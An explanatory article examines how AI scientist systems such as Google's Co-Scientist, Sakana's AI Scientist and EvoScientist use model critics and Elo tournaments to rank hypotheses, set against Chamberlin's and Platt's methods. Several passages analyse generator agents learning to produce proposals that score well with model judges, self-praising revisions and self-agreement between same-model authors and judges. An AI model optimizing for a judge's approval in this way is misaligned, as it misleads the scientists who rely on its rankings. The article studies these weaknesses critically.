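# Critic, reflection and tournament agents in AI scientist systems: do they produce strong rival hypotheses?

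## Background: rival hypotheses and systems that judge their own ideas

An AI scientist system is software that uses language models to propose hypotheses, review them, plan tests and, in some systems, run the tests and write up the results. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) traces the ambition to automate research back to the early 1970s and to programs such as DENDRAL and the Automated Mathematician. Most later attempts worked inside a search space that people had defined beforehand, such as a list of possible materials. A language model can write a plausible hypothesis on almost any subject within seconds, without such a list.

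Ideas have therefore become cheap to generate, but testing them is often still slow and expensive. Lu and colleagues put the cost of a complete machine-written paper, including experiments, at under 15 dollars, and say that their system can produce hundreds of papers in a week. Their system works in machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program. In biology, somebody has to grow cells, and Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) note in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that a hypothesis from an AI system can take decades to validate. No laboratory can test everything that a model proposes, so there has to be some way to choose which hypotheses to test.

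Builders of these systems also use language models for much of the selection among hypotheses. A *critic* agent, called a reflection agent in some systems, is a model call instructed to review a hypothesis or a paper and report its flaws. A *model judge* is a language model that scores an output or chooses the better of two. Critics and judges largely determine which ideas scientists see. Laboratories rarely test low-ranked ideas, so a poor ranking can go unnoticed for a long time. How much trust the top-ranked hypothesis deserves depends on how strong its rivals were and whether the judge could tell which was better.

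### Three systems

Sakana AI and its university partners released the AI Scientist in August 2024. A person supplies a broad direction in machine learning and a small working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The system then proposes research ideas, discards those too close to published work, changes the code, runs the experiments and drafts a paper, which a model reviews. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* on 26 March 2026. Sakana AI says it covers both the first system and an improved second version.

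Google released a preprint on Co-Scientist in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, on 19 May 2026. A scientist states a research goal, and a group of agents, all Gemini models with different instructions, returns ranked hypotheses and a research proposal. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the system ranks hypotheses with an Elo tournament because it can explore thousands of research directions. Hypotheses are compared in pairs and gain or lose points, as chess players do. The first trials were mostly in biomedicine, and scientists did the laboratory work.

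FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, presented Robin in a preprint in May 2025, and *Nature* published the paper on the same day as Google's. The user enters the name of a disease. Robin searches the literature, chooses a laboratory test that mimics some part of the disease, and proposes drugs that might perform well in that test. A model judge then ranks the drugs. After people have done the experiments, another agent analyses the data and Robin proposes the next round. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried the system on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed 30 drugs, and the researchers tested the top five first in the lab. FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". Nature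 Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is more modest and reports that the Google and FutureHouse teams both stress that a scientist would always stay in the loop.

### Why science wants rivals

People have long complained that authors judge their own ideas too kindly. The geologist Chamberlin described how this happens in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture that *Science* printed in February 1890. An investigator meets something new and explains it too early. The explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted one, and finally a "ruling theory" that governs which facts the investigator looks for. Chamberlin blamed the investigator's parental affection for the idea. Once an explanation seems satisfactory, its author picks out and magnifies the facts that suit it and neglects the others without noticing. Claiming to hold the idea tentatively gives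 little protection, because the author is then, in Chamberlin's phrase, only "lovingly tentative".

His remedy was to list every reasonable explanation at the outset and work on all of them. An investigator who has proposed several hypotheses has less reason to favour any one of them. Chamberlin also expected the investigator to find facts that testing a single hypothesis would not have revealed, because each hypothesis suggests its own tests.

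In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist Platt (1964) made this idea stricter. In his procedure, a scientist writes down alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. One of his examples is benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists once had two accounts of the bonds in the ring. In the first, two kinds of bond alternate, and in the second, all six bonds are equivalent. Replacing two of the hydrogen atoms with other groups should give five different compounds under the first account and three under the second. Chemists found three, so they could reject the first account without arguing about which was more elegant or better written.

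Platt compared the procedure to a branching computer program, in which the next step depends on the last result. He conceded that someone still has to invent the hypotheses and the experiment that distinguishes between them. AI scientist systems try to invent both.

Platt told a possibly apocryphal story about a chemistry professor who explains to his class why a certain bond is longer in one compound than in another. When a student objects that the table lists it as shorter, the professor replies that this is easy to understand too, and gives a different reason. Platt's point was that a theory that can explain either result rules out neither, and so predicts nothing. Language models can likewise write a fluent rationale for almost any finding, and that rationale is also what a critic reads.

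The later article *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* reports that Platt has been severely criticised for idealising a few favoured fields and for weaknesses in his historical account. Elliott and Brook (2007), in *Revisiting Chamberlin*, suspect that many supporters of Chamberlin's method do not fully appreciate where it came from. An assessment of AI systems can leave out most of the disputed parts of both texts, because it needs only the principle that a hypothesis becomes more credible when it survives a comparison it could have lost.

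### Rival explanations and competing candidates

Hypotheses can compete in two senses. A *rival explanation* accounts for the same facts as another hypothesis, but the two cannot both be true. A *competing candidate* competes with others for attention or laboratory time, though all of them could be true.

Gene transfer between bacteria provides a case of rival explanations. Stretches of bacterial DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands travel from cell to cell in virus-like particles. An island makes its own protein shell, but to inject its DNA into the next cell it needs a tail, which it takes from a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). This should limit the island to bacteria that the phage's tail can attach to. Yet biologists found such islands across a broad range of bacterial groups, as the microbiology newsletter post *ay ay ay ai* recounts, and the puzzle was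 how they got there. Gottweis and colleagues later put this question to Co-Scientist.

One possible answer is that the shell can acquire a tail only inside the cell, from a phage infecting that same cell, and that the island spreads widely because some of those phages have tails that fit many species. Another is that the cell releases shells without tails, which then pick up tails outside, including tails from phages of other species. These cannot both be right, and they lead to different experimental predictions. If the second is correct, the fluid around burst cells should contain tailless shells, and adding tails from a foreign phage should carry the DNA into that phage's host. If the first is correct, the added tails should make no difference. The first explanation was a serious rival, because researchers on these islands assumed for a time that the tail had to come from inside the same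 cell.

Robin proposed two drugs for macular degeneration, Y-27632 and ripasudil, as possible ways to make certain retinal cells better at engulfing debris. Both could work. They block the same enzyme, rho kinase, so if one does well in the test, the other becomes more promising. With rival explanations, by contrast, evidence for one counts against the other.

A ranking of candidates is still useful, for example to a laboratory that can test only five drugs out of 30 and has to choose where to start. But it only suggests which candidate to try first, and doesn't test the reasoning that all the candidates share. Every drug on Robin's first list rested on the assumption that more engulfing of debris would help against the disease. Finding rivals to that assumption would mean going back to the ten disease mechanisms that Robin listed before it chose a test, and even those could all contribute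 to the disease at once.

Chamberlin was aware of such mixtures, and his main example was the origin of the Great Lakes. Some geologists held that the basins were old river valleys whose outlets had become blocked, some that glaciers had dug them out, and some that the earth's crust had sagged beneath them. Chamberlin thought that all three were partly true and that the real problem was how much each had contributed. So his "family of hypotheses" is not always a set of rivals in Platt's sense. Its members become rivals when they are specific enough to contradict each other, as when one says that glaciers contributed most and another says that sagging did. An AI system that offers five causes of a disease, each with a paragraph of support, may have given a reasonable survey of the field without producing any rival hypotheses.

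### Strawmen and self-agreement

A rival explanation is a *strong rival* if it fits the known evidence about as well as the favoured one and predicts something different. A *strawman rival* is an alternative so weak that the favoured hypothesis is bound to beat it. Suppose a system compared the idea of borrowed tails with the proposal that the same island had evolved separately in every species that carries it. The borrowed-tails idea would be certain to win, so the win would be no evidence for it. Generating many rivals does not solve this problem, because a model can write 50 weak ones almost as easily as one, and the favoured hypothesis will look thoroughly tested after beating them all.

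A comparison of hypotheses can go wrong because of the judge as well as the rivals. *Self-agreement* occurs when a judge approves a hypothesis because of something it shares with the model that wrote it, such as training, style or blind spots, rather than because of the hypothesis's merit. This is a clear risk in a system like Co-Scientist, where Gemini models both write and review the hypotheses.

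Drawing up several hypotheses, as Chamberlin proposed, guards against favouring one of them but not against an error they all contain. A system that writes all the competing hypotheses itself is, in his terms, the parent of them all, so it need not favour any. But if the model has absorbed a mistaken belief from the literature, every hypothesis may repeat it, and a reviewer with the same training is likely to miss it.

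Agreement alone, however, does not prove that anything has gone wrong. Two competent chemists with the same training will agree about most things, often because they are right. Well-founded agreement and self-agreement look the same from the outside, and more rounds of review by the same model will not distinguish them. Telling them apart requires something that neither the author nor the judge supplied, such as a known answer, a judge with a different background or an experiment.

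### What to ask of a system, and what could answer

This raises three questions about any system that ranks its own ideas: whether the alternatives make different predictions, whether the favourite could lose, and whether the judge has any information that the author lacks.

Requiring hypotheses to make different predictions is stricter than requiring each to be testable. Platt recommended that scientists ask of every new theory, "But sir, what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" A drug candidate can easily pass this test without having a rival, because researchers can give cells the drug and see whether they engulf more. Two hypotheses are rivals only if some observation would be consistent with one but not the other, and a system that has found real rivals should be able to name that observation.

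The favoured hypothesis is almost certain to win if its rivals are weak or if the judge always picks text in its style. For example, if the judge chose the longer and more confident text every time, a hypothesis written that way would win however good its rivals were.

A model told to criticize a hypothesis it wrote has no new facts to judge it by. Rereading may still help, just as people catch mistakes in their own drafts the next morning. A judge that has searched the literature, run the code or seen laboratory data has an advantage, unless the hypothesis's author had already used the same material. Human experts bring experience from outside the model, though they too have ruling theories.

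Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has limits. Published designs show what a critic receives and what its verdict can change, but a sensible design may work badly. Theory can establish what a ranking would mean if certain assumptions held. Developers' own tests can compare rankings with known answers, but on tasks the developers chose. Expert ratings measure whether specialists find an idea novel and plausible, not whether it is true. Controlled experiments on model critics and judges can isolate a single bias, though often with material simpler than a research hypothesis. Records of real runs show whether the alternatives differed and whether criticism changed anything. A laboratory experiment can show that a selected hypothesis was wrong or give it real support, but it can test the selection itself only if researchers also test hypotheses that the system ranked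 low.

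## How Google's Co-Scientist reviews and ranks hypotheses

The running example in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* is a hypothesis about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Google has not released the source code, but the paper's supplement contains the prompts, pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) and excerpts of what the agents wrote about the ALS hypothesis. These show what the critics look for and what the judge has to decide. The pseudocode is simpler than the system described in the main text and contradicts that description in a few places.

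### From a research goal to a hypothesis

In the ALS example, the scientist wants to find a new way in which phosphorylation of a nuclear pore protein could cause the disease, and to propose a feasible experiment. Nuclear pores are channels that let molecules in and out of a cell's nucleus, and phosphorylation attaches a phosphate group to a protein. The system converts the goal into a short list of criteria: the hypothesis should be novel, feasible and correct, and should explain the mechanism in detail. It then copies these criteria into the prompts of both the agents that write hypotheses and the agent that compares them.

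A Supervisor agent manages a queue of tasks. In the pseudocode, every new hypothesis goes to review and every reviewed hypothesis enters the tournament. When the queue is empty, the Supervisor schedules more matches, and if the hypotheses have stopped improving, it also schedules a task to revise the best ones. The loop stops when the run reaches a maximum number of hypotheses or of matches per hypothesis. These limits don't depend on how many hypotheses the evidence has ruled out, so a run can end with many remaining.

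The Generation agent writes hypotheses in several ways. It can search the web, summarise the articles it finds and build on them. It can work out a chain of testable assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were all true. It can also use existing hypotheses and feedback to find areas the run has not explored, or simulate a debate among experts.

In that debate, the same model plays every expert. The prompt instructs it to open with three distinct hypotheses, then ask clarifying questions, point out weaknesses, suggest improvements and end each turn with a refined version. After three to five turns, or ten at most, the model writes one final hypothesis. The prompt calls for collaboration, and no expert is assigned to defend any of the three ideas. Two of them are dropped or merged into the third before the Reflection agent reviews any of them. If one of those two was the strongest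 rival to the final hypothesis, the tournament will not include it unless the system proposes it again.

The example hypothesis concerns TDP-43, a protein that forms clumps outside the nucleus of affected nerve cells in most cases of ALS. It proposes that stress in the cell chemically alters two nuclear pore proteins, Nup98 and Nup62, for example by phosphorylation. The altered proteins would then hold TDP-43 at the pore for too long, and the trapped TDP-43 would disrupt traffic in and out of the nucleus. To test this, the agent suggests growing motor neurons from the reprogrammed cells of patients and healthy people, stressing them with drugs or heat, and measuring the changes to the two pore proteins.

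### Six kinds of review

The Reflection agent is the system's critic. It has six kinds of review, and only some of them rely on a literature search.

| Review | What it checks | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Correctness, quality, novelty and safety, so that the system can quickly discard unsuitable hypotheses | No |
| Full | Correctness, quality and novelty in the light of published articles, including the assumptions and reasoning | Yes |
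| Deep verification | Each assumption separately, after breaking it into smaller ones | None described |
| Observation | Whether the hypothesis explains published findings better than existing explanations do | Yes, to find the articles |
| Simulation | Where the mechanism or the experiment might fail if it ran step by step | None described |
| Recurrent | The same things as a full review, with extra attention to problems that came up in earlier reviews and matches | Presumably, as in the full review |

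The full review of the ALS hypothesis lists related articles and then examines the assumptions. It rates the idea that stress changes the nuclear pore proteins Nup98 and Nup62 as plausible but needing an experiment. It finds support in the literature for a link between disrupted nuclear transport and ALS, but leaves open whether the disruption causes the disease or results from it. The weakest point is that the proposal does not properly explain why motor neurons in particular die, since all cells with a nucleus have pores and suffer stress. A separate novelty review sorts the parts of the hypothesis into known and new. For example, the misplacement of TDP-43 is well documented, but stress-induced changes to Nup98 and Nup62 as a starting point for ALS appear to be new.

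A human reviewer might well raise the same points, but they mostly concern gaps in the proposal. None of the published critiques includes another mechanism that would explain the same facts. The closest is that TDP-43 might be trapped either before or after it starts to clump, and if it is trapped after, something else must have caused the clumping.

Deep verification evaluates each assumption independently, out of context. If an assumption is wrong, the agent decides whether it was fundamental to the hypothesis and leaves lesser errors for later revision. This can catch a mistake that is easy to miss in a long argument, but the agent may also test an easier claim than the one the hypothesis depends on. The published excerpt examines the assumption that cellular stress causes changes such as phosphorylation, which is standard cell biology, and concludes that the evidence strongly supports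 it. But the ALS hypothesis depends on the narrower claim that stress causes these changes on Nup98 and Nup62, which the full review had marked as unverified.

In another version of this review, the model generates probing questions about a proposal and then answers them. One proposal was to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, with a drug called reparixin. One question was why blocking two related receptors should be enough when this cancer often becomes resistant to drugs with a single target. This was a serious objection to the proposal. The answer gave several reasons, with a caveat that they guaranteed nothing, but ended by praising the study plan as a methodical way to test the drug, leaving the doubt about whether it would work unresolved.

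The observation review comes closest to testing a rival explanation. The model receives the hypothesis and a published article, and lists the article's observations. For each one, it must assess whether the cause is already known and whether the observation would be expected if the hypothesis were true. It must also look for observations that contradict the hypothesis. It then chooses one of five verdicts: already explained, other explanations more likely, missing piece, neutral or disproved. Platt would probably have approved of the prompt's rule that the verdict must be neutral if the observations do not disprove the hypothesis and would be expected whether or not it is true.

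This review is a limited test of rivals because it compares a hypothesis with explanations the model already knows or finds in the article, not with the hypothesis's opponents in the tournament. According to the paper, the review also often finds nothing important, as happened with the ALS hypothesis. When it finds favourable observations, the system adds a summary of them to the hypothesis, where later judges can read it, but the paper doesn't describe a similar step for unfavourable ones.

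In the published example of an observation review, the hypothesis is that the bacterial islands travel between species partly with the help of phage tails and partly inside vesicles, small bubbles that bacteria shed from their outer membrane. Such islands are widespread in bacteria that readily produce vesicles, and the review counted this as support. But they could be just as widespread there if they travelled only with the help of tails, so under the prompt's own rule the review should probably have rated this observation neutral. The hypothesis is also hard to contradict, because it allows transfer both with tails and without them. Even if an experiment showed that tails were essential in one case, islands could still travel inside vesicles in others.

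In the simulation review, the model works through the mechanism or experiment step by step and notes where it could fail. The paper acknowledges that this assumes large language models may have developed an internal model of science good enough to predict what would happen. The simulation adds no new data, so if Gemini's internal model of how a protein behaves is wrong, the same error could appear in both the hypothesis and its simulation.

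The paper does not make entirely clear what happens to a hypothesis that gets a bad review. According to the main text, the initial review discards flawed hypotheses, deep verification looks for errors that would justify filtering a hypothesis out, and the system excludes any hypothesis it considers unsafe. In the pseudocode, however, the system runs a full review and a deep verification, saves both, and sends the hypothesis on to the tournament regardless of the results. The pseudocode is probably simplified, but the paper does not report how often each review rejects a hypothesis.

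### What happens in a match

Each hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1200. After every match, the system uses the result to update both hypotheses' ratings. The pseudocode omits the update formula and the K-factor, the constant that determines how far a single result can move a rating. Without the K-factor, an outsider cannot tell how many matches a good hypothesis would need to recover from one poor verdict.

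A hundred hypotheses make 4,950 possible pairs, so the Ranking agent has to choose which to compare. According to the main text, it favors pairs with similar content and gives priority to hypotheses that are new or near the top of the ranking. The pseudocode instead mentions new hypotheses and those with similar *ratings*. The system compares top-ranked hypotheses through simulated debates with several turns, and lower-ranked ones through a single comparison, which takes less computation. A hypothesis that loses its early matches therefore gets lower priority for later matches and less careful judging in them.

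In the single comparison, the prompt gives the model the research goal, the criteria, both hypotheses and a review of each. The model must briefly explain which hypothesis is better and end with the number 1 or 2. It cannot declare a draw or answer that the two hypotheses are compatible. It must also ignore any numerical scores in the reviews, because they may not be comparable from one review to another.

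The debate prompt contains the same material and instructions to simulate a panel of experts who must choose one idea to implement. The panel should consider whether each hypothesis is likely to be correct, how useful, detailed and original it is, and whether it is desirable to carry out. These criteria are sensible for a laboratory deciding where to spend its money, but they also mean that a hypothesis can win because it is more convenient to study or more fully described, even if its opponent is more likely to be true.

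The two prompts provide no articles or data beyond what the hypotheses and reviews contain, so the judge depends heavily on the Reflection agent's reviews. If the Reflection agent missed a relevant experiment, the judge can account for that experiment only if it learned about it in training.

The pseudocode and the prompt also differ on who takes part in the debate. In the pseudocode, two scientists each defend one hypothesis, while the prompt describes experts with no prior leaning towards either. This matters for a hypothesis that looks weak at first, because an advocate would have to find the best case for it, whereas an impartial panel can agree without anyone having looked for that case.

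The published ALS match follows the prompt. Idea 1 is the hypothesis about trapped TDP-43. Idea 2 concerns the integrated stress response, a set of reactions by which cells cope with damage. Scientists usually regard this response as a consequence of the disease, but in Idea 2 it is the trigger, and changes to certain fats inside the neuron are also involved. Three simulated experts discuss the two ideas. One wonders whether trapped TDP-43 is really different from the misplaced TDP-43 that researchers have studied for years, and asks if any experiment could distinguish them. Another asks the proponents of Idea 2 for their evidence, but the panel has no proponents. A third mentions reports that long-lasting, low-level stress responses can do harm, but does not develop the point in the published excerpt.

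The panel chooses Idea 1 because it offers a clear path to an experiment, uses standard methods and has many commercial antibodies available. Its members regard Idea 2 as a gamble with little evidence. One member says the more grounded idea is preferable because they can choose only one. This is a defensible way to choose a project, but most of these reasons don't help determine which mechanism causes ALS.

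The two ideas also may not be rival explanations. A neuron could have both an overactive stress response and TDP-43 stuck at its pores, and since Idea 1 begins with cellular stress, one might lead to the other. They conflict only if each is proposed as the event that starts the disease. Researchers could then test them against each other by checking which change appears first, or whether blocking one prevents the other. Nobody on the simulated panel suggests such a test in the excerpt, and the prompt has no instruction to propose one.

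### How the results shape the next hypotheses

Google DeepMind compares the tournament to the methods behind AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its programs for the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II. Those programs improved partly by playing against versions of themselves. Co-Scientist also uses repeated matches, but a language model picks the winner, whereas the rules decide who wins at Go. The system can therefore get better at winning matches without its hypotheses becoming any truer. Gemini itself also does not change during a run; only the set of hypotheses and the text of the prompts do.

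The Proximity agent measures how similar each pair of hypotheses is, for example by converting the texts into lists of numbers and comparing those. The system uses the results to group related ideas, remove duplicates and arrange matches. Two rival explanations can have almost the same wording, such as "an island's shell gets its tail inside the cell" and "an island's shell gets its tail outside the cell". Matching similar hypotheses would pair these rivals, but it would also pair two versions of the same idea that share every important assumption. A match between those versions can show which is better written or more detailed, but it doesn't test the assumptions they share.

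The Evolution agent produces many such versions. In the pseudocode, it takes the top five hypotheses and asks the model to combine the best parts of two, simplify another, or use the set as inspiration for something unconventional. It can also search for articles to fill gaps in an argument or make an experiment more practical. Each revision enters as a new hypothesis, goes through review and starts with a rating of 1200, while the original keeps its place and rating. A revision that makes an idea worse should therefore lose to the original.

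This is a useful safeguard against bad edits, but the revision has an advantage that may have little to do with the science, because it can respond to criticism that did not exist when the parent was written. One proposal, for treating leukaemia with a compound called KIRA6, had evidently been revised this way. According to its conclusion, the new material addresses "the feedback from the previous version" and provides a strong rationale. A judge comparing the two versions would presumably read this self-praise as part of the hypothesis.

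Combining rival hypotheses creates a different problem, because it removes the conflict that would have made a test informative. The merged hypothesis may look more complete to a judge and be harder to refute, like the one that allowed gene transfer both with and without tails. The paper does not say whether that one came from a merger. Sometimes the truth is a mixture of causes, as Chamberlin thought about the Great Lakes, but then the hypothesis needs to specify how much each cause contributes.

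The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debate transcripts and summarises the recurring criticisms. The system appends this summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round. The paper illustrates the benefit with an ALS drug that cannot get from the blood into the brain. If 90% of reviews mention this problem, the summary can lead all later reviews to check for it, but the summary will omit the problem if no review mentions it.

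The agents that write hypotheses and the agents that review them both receive this feedback, so the writing agents learn what the reviewing agents rate highly. That can improve the hypotheses, or merely produce proposals that score well in review. The developers recognised a version of this risk, and say that the Generation agent uses the feedback selectively to avoid fitting its ideas too closely to the critiques.

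The meta-review for the ALS goal is quite perceptive. It reports that hypotheses very commonly had difficulty showing that a proposed mechanism starts the disease and is not a by-product of something else. It recommends discussing alternative explanations and running experiments that follow the order of events over time, or that switch off the supposed cause to see whether the damage still occurs. Hypotheses that followed this advice would be more likely to contradict each other, because two mechanisms cannot both be the first event in the same cell. Judges may also see the advice, since the feedback goes to every agent, but their instructions are still to say which idea is better.

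At the end of the run, the Meta-review agent turns the top hypotheses (ten in the pseudocode) into a research overview, and can suggest experts to contact. The ALS overview covers problems with mitochondria, RNA processing, and protein folding and transport, among others. It describes these areas as interrelated and gives a rationale and experiments for each. Some entries include the question of whether a defect is a cause or a consequence, but the overview reads as a survey of promising directions. Scientists would mostly have to work out for themselves which results would support one direction and count against another.

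### Could a strong rival win?

The design does not require the two hypotheses in a match to make different predictions. With an extra sentence or two in its prompt, the judge could be told to name an observation that would favour one hypothesis over the other, and to report when it cannot find any. This would help to separate rival explanations from competing candidates. The tournament can currently rank both kinds, but the ranking does not show which are which.

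A top-ranked hypothesis can lose its place because it is still compared with others, including new hypotheses, which get priority, and revised versions of itself. But a loss only lowers a hypothesis's rating, whereas in Platt's procedure a failed prediction eliminates it. A hypothesis that contradicts a well-established fact could therefore keep a high rating if it won enough matches on detail or originality. The "disproved" verdict in the observation review seems the natural point at which to reject it, but the paper does not explain what happens after that verdict.

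The judge's limited independence is the weakest part of the design. In the published study, every agent ran on Gemini 2.0 models, and giving them different prompts does not change their training. According to the paper, the framework would also work with other models or a combination of them, so Google could have another company's model judge the matches. This should reduce any preference for Gemini's style, but it would not remove errors that both models had learned from the same literature.

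The critics can draw on search results as well as what Gemini learned in training. According to Google DeepMind, most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses, using web search and databases such as ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) and UniProt (proteins). But the agent that generated a hypothesis may already have read the same articles. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* acknowledges that the system relies on open-access literature and lacks access to many negative results. If a laboratory tried an idea unsuccessfully and never published the result, the idea will look untested to both agents.

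AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, offers a more independent check because its predictions don't depend on how well Gemini argues for a hypothesis. In one demonstration, Co-Scientist proposed changes to the protein OCT4, and AlphaFold predicted that the altered protein would remain stable. This prediction covered only stability, and the paper stresses that laboratory work would be needed to show whether the changes improved the protein as intended.

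The most direct way to add a strong rival is for a scientist to supply one. Users can write reviews, refine the goal and enter their own hypotheses in the tournament, where the system ranks them alongside its own and may combine the two. A specialist could enter an explanation that Gemini had not generated, or one they believe and want to see challenged, but Gemini would still judge the matches. In the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour on the initial prompt and about three hours on the final review and selection. Someone with only a few hours will probably concentrate on the top of the list, and could easily miss a strong rival that Gemini had ranked too low.

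### The same tournament with real experiments

*EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei and two Dutch universities that adopts the Elo tournament for AI research. A Researcher agent searches the literature, then proposes, reviews and refines ideas to produce up to 21 candidates. The tournament ranks these by novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. It uses pairwise comparisons because they can give a stable ranking from noisy judgements, without requiring a judge to score consistently on an absolute scale.

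None of the four criteria measures correctness. Feasibility is somewhat related to correctness, but a feasible experiment can still show that the idea being tested was wrong. An idea can also gain points for being clearly written without being better science.

Unlike Co-Scientist, EvoScientist runs experiments on its winning idea during a run, so it can reject an idea because of experimental results as well as by comparing it with other written ideas. The system expands the winning idea into a full proposal, and an Engineer agent writes the code and carries out the experiments. The system records the direction as unsuccessful if the agent cannot produce working code within its budget, or if a model analysing the results classifies the new method as a failure, for instance because it does worse than existing methods. Later runs on related topics can retrieve that record.

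However, the system tests only the winning idea this way. It also summarises the top three ideas as promising directions and stores them in the same memory, so two untested ideas can influence future research. Because the lower-ranked candidates are never tested, the results cannot show whether a better idea lost the tournament.

Lyu and colleagues compared EvoScientist with seven other systems on 30 research questions, using a Gemini model as judge. Three human experts with doctorates also judged the comparisons with four of the seven. EvoScientist won more comparisons than it lost against every system on every criterion, with both kinds of judge. The human verdicts make it unlikely that the result is due only to a Gemini judge's bias toward another Gemini model's output. But the comparison used the same four criteria as EvoScientist's tournament, so it rewarded qualities the system had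 already selected for. The team also tested versions without the memory of past successes and failures, and these did worse on novelty and feasibility. They didn't test a version without the tournament, so its contribution is unknown.

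## How Sakana's, FutureHouse's and Stanford's systems criticise and select ideas

Neither version of Sakana's AI Scientist runs a tournament between hypotheses. Its experiments are computer programs that run for at most two hours, so the system can test an idea without first debating whether it is worth testing. FutureHouse's Robin compares its candidates in pairs because each drug test takes laboratory work. The Virtual Lab, from Stanford University, places a critic in a simulated research meeting.

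### Sakana's first version

A run of the first AI Scientist starts with a small working program and one or two example ideas, such as changing the learning rate (the size of the steps in which a network learns). The model then generates about 50 more. At each step it reads the archive of earlier ideas and adds a variation or a new direction, a method Lu and colleagues took from evolutionary computation. The same model writes each idea's title and experimental plan and scores the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It refines the idea over several rounds of *reflection*, rereading its own work and trying to improve it.

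In a run on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed splitting the noise-removing network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for local detail. It rated this idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty. Lu and colleagues comment that language models tend to overestimate ideas in this way.

The next filter is a literature check. The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds and discards the idea if it finds something too similar. This brings in outside information, but the model that proposed the idea still decides what counts as too similar. For ideas about diffusion models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 49 of its own 51 as novel, while Meta's Llama 3.1 classified only 31 of 51. We can't tell from these counts whether Llama had less original ideas or a stricter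 standard.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, failed experiments eliminated more ideas than the literature check did. Experiments failed for 11 of Claude's 49 remaining ideas and 24 of GPT-4o's 41. But a crash mostly shows that the model could not write the program, so the hypothesis may still have been right. Of the ideas whose experiments ran, all 38 of Claude's and 16 of GPT-4o's 17 became papers.

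In the full design, a model reviews each finished paper, and its scores go into the archive, where they can influence later ideas. For the published runs, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for reviews because this was faster, so the reviewer had no influence on which ideas the system proposed or tested. The team noticed no drop in the average review score after this change. This suggests that the feedback was not contributing much, though the evidence is weak because the paper gives no details of the comparison.

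### Testing the automated reviewer against people

The reviewer in the first version is GPT-4o, given one example review and the review guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It reads the text of a paper, lists strengths and weaknesses, gives several scores and decides whether to accept or reject the paper. It then revises its review over five rounds of reflection. The system collects five of these reviews, and GPT-4o combines them in a *meta-review*, acting as the senior academic who makes the decision at a conference.

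Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with real ones from ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, which publishes both its acceptances and its rejections. ICLR rejects most submissions, so a reviewer that rejected everything would often be right. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing gives about 0.5. Lu and colleagues repeated the test for the 2026 *Nature* paper with a newer reviewer based on OpenAI's o4-mini.

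| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 500 from ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 31% | 39% |
| o4-mini | 1,000 from ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |

The human figures come from an experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. They measure how well one committee's decisions matched the other's. The papers o4-mini judged came from a different conference, so the comparison is inexact, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They tested the 2025 papers separately because o4-mini could not have seen those decisions in training. Its balanced accuracy was slightly lower on these papers, but the difference is within the margin of error.

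The human committee and the o4-mini reviewer have similar balanced accuracies but make very different kinds of mistakes. The human committee rejected many papers that the other committee accepted, while the o4-mini reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. If 30 out of 100 papers deserved acceptance, the o4-mini reviewer, with its 2025 error rates, would accept 25 of those 30 but also 36 of the other 70, so most of the papers it accepted would be bad. The human committee would accept 14 good papers and 12 bad ones. The human committee's errors are probably preferable for deciding which ideas are worth a laboratory's time.

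A reviewer's leniency depends heavily on the model and on the acceptance threshold developers set. GPT-4o's own decisions matched ICLR's 70% of the time, but it rejected 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted. Lu and colleagues obtained the more balanced result in the table by ignoring its decisions and counting every score of 6 or more as an acceptance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers ICLR had rejected, so the team had to raise its threshold to 8. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because even a lenient reviewer has to choose one of the two candidates.

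Lu and colleagues also compared review scores on the ICLR 2022 papers. Two human reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.14, while GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score. The team concluded that the model's scores agree with the average reviewer's more closely than individual reviewers' scores agree with each other. This comparison favours the model, because an average is less noisy than a single score and a person's scores would also agree with it more closely. If individual scores correlate at 0.14, one reviewer's score should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others. On this measure the model was probably no better than an ordinary reviewer, and may have been slightly worse.

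Reflection and the example review each raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about two percentage points. Combining five reviews made the verdict less variable but did not noticeably improve it. This would be expected if the reviews shared most of their mistakes, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between reviews.

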